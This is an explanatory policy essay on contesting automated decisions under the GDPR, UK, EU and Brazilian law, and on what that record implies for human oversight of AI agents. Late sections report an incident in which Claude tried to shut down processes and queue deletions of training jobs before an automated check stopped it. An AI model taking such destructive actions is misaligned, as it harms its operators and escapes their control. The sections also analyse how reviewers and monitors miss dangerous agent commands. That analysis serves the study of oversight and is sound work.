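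**A second reviewer**, as on Uber's risk team, may help less than expected. In a 2000 flight simulation study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as individuals to follow an automated instruction that contradicted the other instruments, and as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Participants in the hiring and lending experiments all decided alone, so those experiments cannot show whether pairs of office workers do better. A second reviewer who does not know the score or the first reviewer's conclusion ought to help more than one who sees both.

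Making it easier to disagree with an algorithm may help as much as any of these measures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool also requires extra effort from officials who reject its recommendations.

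### How fair a review seems to the person affected

Other experiments examine which review procedures the people affected by a decision regard as fair. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. The options varied in who reviewed it, whether the affected person could take part and how long the review took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of a favourable outcome.

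In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This result is less favourable to human oversight than the previous study's, but the two are compatible, because people can prefer a human to a machine for an appeal without being much reassured by human involvement in the original process.

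Participants in both studies judged descriptions of a procedure and could not observe whether the reviewer caught mistakes. Most real applicants cannot observe this either. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 justified challenges and follow the same review procedure, but one corrects 60 of the refusals and the other corrects none. Someone who reads descriptions of the two procedures will find them equally fair. A review can therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it more accurate, and a lender that measures only customer satisfaction might not notice that errors remain.

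People have good reasons to value a hearing even if they lose. But if Anna accepts the refusal because a courteous person confirmed it, she is less likely to complain to the data protection authority, and the missed payment that is not hers stays in her file.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, turned this worry into an argument about the law itself in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight, including the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

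1. Governments use algorithms that make serious mistakes, and the policies rely on human overseers to prevent the resulting harm.
2. The evidence indicates that people cannot reliably do this. They defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and bring biases of their own.
3. So a requirement of human oversight does not provide the protection it promises.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm easier to defend. An agency can say that a human decides, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.
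5. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

The second step needs the most support, and the experiments provide much of it. The staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode good and bad advice alike, and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice. The call workers in Allegheny County are the obvious counter-example. They missed some false scores but were still quite useful, and they had independent information that most laboratory participants lack. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people often fail to correct algorithmic errors under ordinary conditions better than the claim that they are unable to.

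A defender of Article 22 can also dispute the third step, because people can enforce a legal requirement that review be meaningful. Without that requirement, neither Uber nor Foodinho would have had to prove anything about its staff. But getting that far took a union, several lawyers and repeated inspections.

The fourth step seems to describe correctly how organisations defend themselves. Austria's employment service, for example, defended its system by saying that its counsellors made the final decisions. Respondents to the Dutch consultation shared Green's worry about who takes the blame.

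Neither people nor algorithms can be assumed to decide better, so the implications of these findings also depend on what would replace the algorithm. If an agency let people decide alone, many errors would remain, as the Los Angeles audit suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct. But it also reports a comparison in which recommendations from a widely used risk tool were wrong more often than judges alone and were needlessly harsh in calling for cash bail.

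Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, with public review before it adopts the system. He does not propose removing the human overseers. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend shifting from reliance on individual overseers to a wider system that monitors outcomes. Both proposals are compatible with a right to contest. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who supervise a stream of outputs, whereas someone who contests a decision can point the reviewer to a particular mistake. His argument is therefore stronger against approving a doubtful system because a human is in the loop than against giving the person affected a way to object.

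### How far laboratory tasks resemble a real review

The experiments contain far more errors than most working systems would. The Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice were given wrong advice in half their cases, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. If a lender's software is wrong on 2% of files, the clerk reviewing them will see about 49 correct outputs for every error. That may make the clerk less alert than the participants were, in which case the laboratory results overstate how well clerks catch errors. But a clerk may learn the software's typical mistakes over several years, which no participant could do in an hour.

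The stakes also differ between experiments and real reviews. Wilson and colleagues discarded 15% of trials because participants had chosen the plainly unqualified candidate. A recruiter who will have to work with the person might pay more attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. But real reviewers also have quotas, managers and colleagues whose decisions they may not want to reverse, and these pressures could easily make them more likely to accept the algorithm's output.

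These trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old models as of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to recognise, so the trials' error rates should not be applied to newer systems.

None of the experiments on reviewers began with a complaint, which is the largest gap in what they show about the right to contest. Participants saw an output and advised, chose or diagnosed. They never received a message such as "this missed payment is not mine" with a bank statement attached. Such a message might stop the reviewer from relying on the score, or the reviewer might treat it as an excuse from someone the software had already rated unreliable. A lender could test this by having staff review contested files with known errors and hiding the original score from a random half of the staff.

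## What other versions of the right show

Lawmakers in the UK, the EU and Brazil have written their own versions of the right to contest an automated decision. Comparing these laws can't isolate the effect of a single feature, because the jurisdictions differ in many other ways and some of the rules are only days old. But the court cases and fines show where people had trouble contesting decisions under the GDPR, and so which of the other rules might have helped them.

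| | Decisions by software alone | Right to contest if staff took a real part | Reviewer | Time to reply | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Banned, with exceptions | No | Human | One month, extendable by two | On request |
| UK, since February 2026 | Allowed, with limits | No | Human | One month, extendable by two | Without a request |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Banned for closing accounts and similar decisions | Yes | Human | Two weeks | In writing for serious decisions |
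| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Left to the GDPR | Yes | Human | Not fixed | On request |
| Brazil | Allowed | No | Human or software | Not fixed | On request |

### Britain's change from a ban to permission

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

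A British lender no longer needs to show that software is necessary for the contract, or to obtain the customer's explicit consent, before using software to refuse a loan. It can rely on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data except "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved public-interest purposes for which a controller need not weigh the effect on the individual. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the controller needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. When it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

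In return, the lender must tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it and enable her to contest the result. These safeguards improve on the GDPR in two respects. A British controller must explain the decision without being asked, whereas people in the EU usually have to request an explanation. The British safeguards also cover decisions authorised by statute, so a benefit claimant in the UK can demand a human review under data protection law itself, while a claimant in the EU depends on the national benefits statute.

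A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a test that the EU's authorities had set out only in guidelines. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. It also lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what does and does not count. A minister could declare that a clerk's ten-second look at a credit score is meaningful, and applicants would then lose all four safeguards. A minister could also use the power to rule out such token checks.

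The Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. Police may withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but must then have a human reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect does not need to know about the decision or ask for a review, which removes the first three of the five steps to a corrected decision. But the suspect also cannot point out the error, so the reviewer has only what is in the file.

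For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who approves every output within a second has had that opportunity. If this test applied to Anna's loan refusal, the clerk's click on "approve" would be enough to take the decision outside the rules. Under the ordinary British test, a court could still find that his involvement was not meaningful.

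### What the British regulator asks of reviewers

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details may change.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who takes a meaningful part in a decision should have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. They should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record. Spot checks do not count, because unchecked decisions remain fully automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The Polish counsellors would therefore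 not have taken a meaningful part merely by entering jobseekers' answers.

Some of the guidance is more lenient. The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By that test, Foodinho's automatic block on riders with expired documents might not be a decision, although the company's excellence score clearly involves an evaluation. The ICO also accepts that a human is meaningfully involved when an automated clock flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. But a manager who only confirms that the clock recorded four late arrivals has not found out whether the employee had permission to come in late.

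The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates human *involvement* before a decision from human *intervention* after it. It says the person reviewing a contested decision should see all the data the system used, along with any new evidence from the person affected. Controllers should tell people how to challenge a decision when they communicate it. A sentence in the refusal letter might do more than a general information campaign to help people who do not know they can complain, like some respondents to the Dutch survey.

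Controllers should also monitor how often reviewers change contested decisions, since frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system. To interpret this reversal rate, they would need to know the error rate among uncontested decisions, which they are not asked to calculate.

### Employers who thought they were not automating

The ICO gathered some evidence of what happened under the old British ban when it spoke to about 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its main finding, that many employers using such software were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Many had described their software as decision support, but the ICO found that often no human took a meaningful part, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.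 A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that employers also did not consistently let candidates challenge the results.

The ICO finished these conversations before the new articles took effect, so the general ban was still in force. It had not stopped these employers, apparently because they did not think it applied to them. The thirty employers are not a representative sample, and the ICO wrote "many" rather than giving a figure. Still, the conversations suggest that replacing a ban with permission may matter less than whether organisations recognise when a decision is solely automated.

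The finding also casts doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that full automation is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. But an employer that mistakes automated rejections for decision support would report none. The assessment also cites a survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they check its output and only 2% reported no oversight, but these answers don't show whether the checks catch errors.

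One clear advantage of permitting automated decisions is that lenders have less reason to disguise them. Under a ban, a lender without a valid exception has a strong reason to add a clerk who approves everything, because full automation would be illegal. A British lender can admit that software decides and offer a review. It still has some reason to add a clerk, because one who seems to take a real part in the decision frees it from all four safeguards.

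A breach of a ban, on the other hand, is comparatively easy for a regulator to prove. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because no human had taken part in some deactivations, and it did not have to assess how well Uber handled drivers' objections. Under the British rules, the lack of a human would not be enough. The ICO would have to show that Uber had no legal ground for using the data or that its safeguards were inadequate, although a failure to inform drivers would probably also be easy to prove.

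### Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have reworded Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed if they meet one of the existing conditions, which are that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

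AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban. "Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" permit the same decisions as long as the conditions stay the same. But the wording matters in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and people can invoke a right more easily than a rule addressed to companies. The change to the contract condition would have had a more direct effect than the change in wording.

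In May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept this looser reading of necessity and combined it with the original right in its recital on Article 22. Under the same recital, a controller should use the less intrusive method where several automated methods are equally effective.

Under the strict reading in WP251, the availability of a less intrusive method rules out the contract exception, even if that method is a human decision. The recital compares automated methods only with one another, so Anna's lender would no longer have to explain why its clerks could not decide on her loan. It might still have to explain why it used 250 pieces of data if 12 would have predicted repayment just as well.

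Supporters argue that the change provides legal certainty. An online lender could in principle hire enough clerks to decide every application, so on a strict view it can never rely on the contract exception. It would have to ask for explicit consent, which most customers would give without reading the request. Anna would lose little if the lender could rely on the contract instead, because the right to human intervention applies in both cases. She could no longer withhold her consent and ask for a human decision from the start, assuming the lender offered one.

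The case against a weaker default is strongest where people have less choice. Uber could argue that it needs software to suspend suspected fraudsters in order to perform its contracts with everyone else. If a court accepted this, drivers would have to contest each suspension after losing income, instead of relying on a rule that a human should review the decision first. Surveys suggest that many would not contest it, so a weaker default mainly affects people who never use the right.

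Putting the change in a recital also undermines the argument that it would provide certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the reform more generally for moving much of its content into non-binding recitals. A court could still hold that "necessary" in Article 22 has its strict meaning, and a lender that relied on the recital would find out only after someone sued.

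Other parts of the Omnibus could affect contestation as much as the change to Article 22. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how companies would be able to refuse abusive access requests or charge for them. The May draft gives requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure as an example of abuse. Uber drivers used access requests to gather evidence for their court cases, and a company might accuse them of this kind of abuse. The accusation should fail if the drivers are only looking for the facts, but it could lead to another dispute before they receive any data. AK Europa also warns that the Commission's planned limits on the duty to inform people could make it harder for them to exercise their rights.

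The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until it does. If the mandate keeps the May wording, the main question for Article 22 will be whether Parliament accepts the recital.

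### Two weeks to answer a driver

The Omnibus would loosen the general rule, but two EU directives give stronger rights to particular groups. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Glovo, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It also gives workers a right to an explanation and a review of significant decisions that an automated system took *or supported*. The Amsterdam courts spent years on whether human reviewers had played a real part in decisions. Under the directive, drivers can demand an answer either way, as long as software at least supported the decision.

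For serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing. A driver who earns €600 a week and cannot work in the meantime would lose €1,200 over those two weeks, compared with about €7,800 over the three months that the GDPR allows in complicated cases. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

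The ban on automated dismissal is easier to evade. If an employee confirms every proposed deactivation, the platform will say that the employee took the decision, and a log showing that someone clicked "confirm" gives a court less to examine than a written reply about a particular trip. But the directive also requires platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and protects those staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. This protection addresses a problem reported at the Polish job centres, where counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors. It does not help if the staff trust the software, as many participants in experiments did.

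Workers can go without these rights if their country misses the deadline for implementing the directive. Directives generally do not bind private companies directly, so a driver in a country without an implementing law could not cite the two-week limit against Uber in court. But the court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the driver might have a claim against the state. The deadline passed only days ago, so no meaningful record of reviews under the directive can exist yet.

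### A human assessment for borrowers

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 takes the same approach to Anna's situation. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and the national rules implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If the assessment of a customer's creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, she can ask the lender for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state her view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that refuses her a loan must tell her about the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

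The directive covers all three versions of Anna's refusal, even the one where a clerk reassesses the file, as long as automated processing was part of the assessment.

This also changes the lender's incentives. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applications a year and 200 applicants contest the refusal. Having a clerk look at every refusal for ten seconds takes about 28 hours, while properly reviewing the 200 contested ones at half an hour each takes 100 hours. Under the GDPR, the lender can avoid the reviews by having the clerk look at every refusal, if a court accepts those brief looks as real human involvement. Under the directive, it must do the reviews anyway, so it gains little from pretending that a human decided.

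The directive does not set a deadline for the review or specify the competence and authority a reviewer needs, so a lender could assign a junior employee who sees only the score and confirms it. Credit agencies also remain a difficulty, because the lender must explain an assessment that may depend on a score the agency calculated. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling helps by giving the customer a claim against the agency if the lender draws strongly on its score.

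### Brazil's review without a human

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have a human review a decision based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, a presidential decree removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. When Congress turned the decree into a statute in 2019, it tried to restore human review, leaving the details to the data protection authority. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, particularly start-ups, unworkable, and Congress did not override the veto. People still have a right to a review, but the law no longer requires a human to do it.

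The law came into force only in September 2020, so the original version never applied and nobody can compare results before and after the change. We can still partly infer what people lost. A lender that reruns the same software on the same data will normally get the same answer. An automated review can therefore help Anna if the lender first deletes the missed payment that belongs to someone else, but not if she relies on a fact that the model does not take as input, such as a job she starts next month.

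In June 2024, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice applied the law to a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed. It held that the information used to exclude a driver is personal data. The platform must therefore tell the driver why it has suspended the account, and the driver can ask for a review and present a defence. In serious cases the platform may suspend the account at once and hear the driver afterwards. The court did not give drivers a general right to return to the platform.

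This judgment gives Brazilian drivers reasons and a chance to respond, which is much of what the three successful drivers in Amsterdam lacked. Drivers may still need a human reviewer, because a right to present a defence has little value unless someone can understand it, and their defences will often concern facts such as a closed road or a passenger who gave the wrong address. Software may be able to assess some of these explanations, and the law leaves that open. But a court can check whether the platform gave reasons more easily than whether a human thought about the case.

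### Who can bring the case

Stronger rights still depend on someone enforcing them, and for platform workers that has mostly been a union or a rights group. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, but they do not have to. The Platform Work Directive goes further for platform workers by giving their representatives information about the automated systems and a part in regular evaluations of their effects. Representatives can also support or represent workers in legal proceedings under national rules. Giving representatives this role is the most promising response to small errors across many decisions, because a representative with data on thousands of trips might see the pattern.

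The British reform did not add a comparable collective procedure. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users who had not joined it, because compensation required proof of the damage each person had suffered. A union can still support individual drivers in Britain, as ADCU did in Amsterdam. But a driver wrongly suspended for three days may have lost only a few hundred pounds, which is rarely enough to justify an individual lawsuit.

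## What carries over to human oversight of advanced AI

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires companies and public bodies that use certain AI systems to appoint people to oversee them, whether or not anyone complains. The record of Article 22 is the closest available evidence of how this requirement might work in practice, but Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, which many newer AI systems do not make.

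### The overseers in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If Anna's bank buys its scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

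According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
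- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the WP251 test for meaningful review. Neither article mentions the time these people need, although a court could treat it as part of "support".

The clause on automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, and nobody has to show that they resist it. Staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment still followed the biased model after being warned about it.

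The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration and border control, where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

### Review without a complaint

Under Article 22, the affected person starts the review. Anna knows that the missed payment is not hers and has every reason to say so, but the right doesn't help applicants who never use it. An overseer under Article 14 is also responsible for people who don't suspect a mistake. However, that overseer works for the bank and has nobody to point the mistake out.

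| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The affected person | The deployer | The affected person |
| When | After the decision | While the system is in use | After the decision |
| If a clerk takes a real part | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| What the affected person can demand | A human review | Nothing | An explanation |

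The third row shows the biggest improvement on the GDPR. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026), a lender cannot avoid the AI Act's rules by adding a clerk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice could disagree with them.

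The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the affected person a limited role. They can ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, but the deployer does not have to reconsider the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

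Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may therefore add little in practice to the GDPR. That seems a little too pessimistic. The Amsterdam and Austrian courts have limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing a software ranking. Article 86 would cover that applicant. Anna needs it less, because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles her to an explanation and a review.

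### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding.

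Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amendments did not postpone it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the general start date as unchanged.

Few people may be able to use the AI Act's right to an explanation before December 2027. That right, in Article 86, covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank could use either point to argue that it owes no explanation for decisions made with a system it uses today. A court might answer that Article 111 exists so that old systems do not have to be redesigned, and that explaining a decision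 does not require a redesign.

Article 111 of the EU AI Act limits the reach of Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A lender that keeps an old system unchanged may never have to meet the oversight requirements, and the provider may go on selling copies of the same model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

National judges have already asked the EU Court about Article 86. In the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia asked whether it entitles a mobile phone customer to learn how software produced her bills. According to EU Law Radar, a second case, C-245/25, raises the question of whether a company satisfies that right if an expert has verified the AI's result. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) thought that neither request could succeed under Article 86, at least not yet. The question about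 the expert still matters because, if the answer is ever yes, a company could replace an explanation with an assurance that an expert had checked the result.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

The best figures on how people supervise advanced AI come from programming. An *AI agent* carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as running commands or sending messages. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

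By itself, the 97% figure proves as little as the Polish job centres' 0.58%, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic tested its reviewers with a known error. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, whereas an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

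Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers rejected six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 out of 116). Having these testers review the commands that the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot.

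Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode, so differences between the users or their projects may explain part of the gap.

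People review an AI agent's plans more actively than its permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of these rejections are probably matters of preference, so they don't prove that users catch errors, but they do suggest that users read the plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does.

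### Testing the lessons of Article 22

Article 22's record suggests that **operators should have to prove that human review is real**, and this applies at least as strongly to advanced AI. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its review was more than symbolic, and many deployers would currently do no better. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart when asked about human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for stopping the system, but not whether that person would notice when it should be stopped.

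Better proof doesn't have to be expensive. Anthropic only had to change the text on a screen, and a bank could put invented loan applications in its clerks' queue. Regulators will also be able to ask for more proof. The European Union has given the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, the power to inspect premises, demand access to systems and make companies keep their data. But the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same company as the provider, so national authorities remain responsible for Anna's bank.

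**Comparing overrides with known errors** is just as useful for overseeing agents. Suppose a team of developers receives 10,000 permission requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and rejects 300. If the team catches dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, only one or two of those rejections prevented any harm, even though 300 rejections look like active oversight. However, planted errors test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought of planting, and a subtle flaw in a long scientific analysis is harder to invent than a command that deletes a database.

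Reviewers also need **information that does not come from the system**. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, probably in part because they had heard the call themselves. A developer who lets an agent write most of the code gradually loses that kind of knowledge. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the developer also needs a log that the agent could not edit. Anthropic gives its automated check such information. The check receives the state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it looks up whether the destination is public before code leaves the computer. A person who sees only the text of the command may be unable to tell a routine upload from a leak.

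The lesson that **disagreeing should take the reviewer no more effort than agreeing** needs some adjustment. UK Home Office officials had to explain only their rejections. Developers face a similar imbalance, since rejecting an agent's command interrupts the work and may require suggesting an alternative, while approving it takes one keystroke. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission requests or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. When the automated check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way without involving the user. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

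Making every kind of disagreement easy may lead reviewers to reject good advice from a system that is usually right. It makes more sense to let reviewers pause the system without giving a reason, but to ask for one before they replace its answer with their own. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires both options but does not require one to be easier than the other.

**Notice and an easy way to contest decisions** carry over wherever a system decides about people. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them, and Article 85 lets people complain to an authority about breaches of the Act. Neither article requires the deployer to reconsider a decision. A better model would be the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to reply in writing within two weeks when a worker asks for a review.

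### Agents without a person to object

The right to contest a decision relies on the person it affects to object. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. If the check had failed, the harm would have fallen on Anthropic, which was supposed to be supervising Claude, and there would have been no rejected applicant to contest the decision.

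The number of actions to review is another obstacle. If an agent takes 3,000 steps a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours, so every agent needs a full-time reviewer. In practice, one person supervises several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions going at once and checks on them when necessary.

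Data protection law can address some of this. Mike argues that a series of automated steps can together trigger Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or access to services is significant. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about Uber's fares. Mike distinguishes being passed over in one transaction, which is not significant enough, from being flagged or downgraded in a way that affects later opportunities. A plumber has no claim if an agent books someone else once, but he may have one if a platform's agents keep ranking him lower because of an old complaint. This approach still works only if the effects accumulate on an identifiable person.

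The AI Act's oversight requirements do not depend on a decision about a person, so they could reach further than the right to contest under data protection law. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating general-purpose products, including chatbots and agents, as high-risk unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. A provider that markets an agent for "any office task" might then have to design it for human oversight because customers could use it to screen job applicants. The agent that nearly deleted Anthropic's training jobs would probably still fall outside the requirements, since managing a company's own computers is not generally among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

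### Harm that a review cannot undo

Someone wrongly refused a loan can usually wait a few weeks for a review. If the applicant wins, they get the money late, and perhaps compensation for the delay. But if an AI system deletes a database that has no backup or publishes a secret, a review cannot reverse the action, so the right to contest it is in effect only a right to ask for compensation.

Article 14's stop button helps only if somebody presses it in time, and it does not reverse what the system has already done. Keeping agents' actions reversible for a while is a more useful equivalent of contestation. A company could delay every deletion for 24 hours, keep backups the agent cannot touch, or hold outgoing messages in a queue. An owner who discovers a mistake the next morning could then still object, as Anna can. This is impossible for some actions, and it would make some agents useless,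 such as a trading agent whose orders wait a day.

### When the system knows more than the reviewer

Most research on Article 22 concerns fairly simple models whose mistakes a trained clerk could recognise with enough information. Supervising a system that is better at the task than its reviewer is a different problem. Suppose the system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers and gets 1% wrong, while a reviewer working alone gets 10% wrong, independently of the system. She will rightly disagree with 9 of its 10 errors and wrongly disagree with 99 of its 990 correct answers. If her view always prevails, there will be 100 errors instead of 10.

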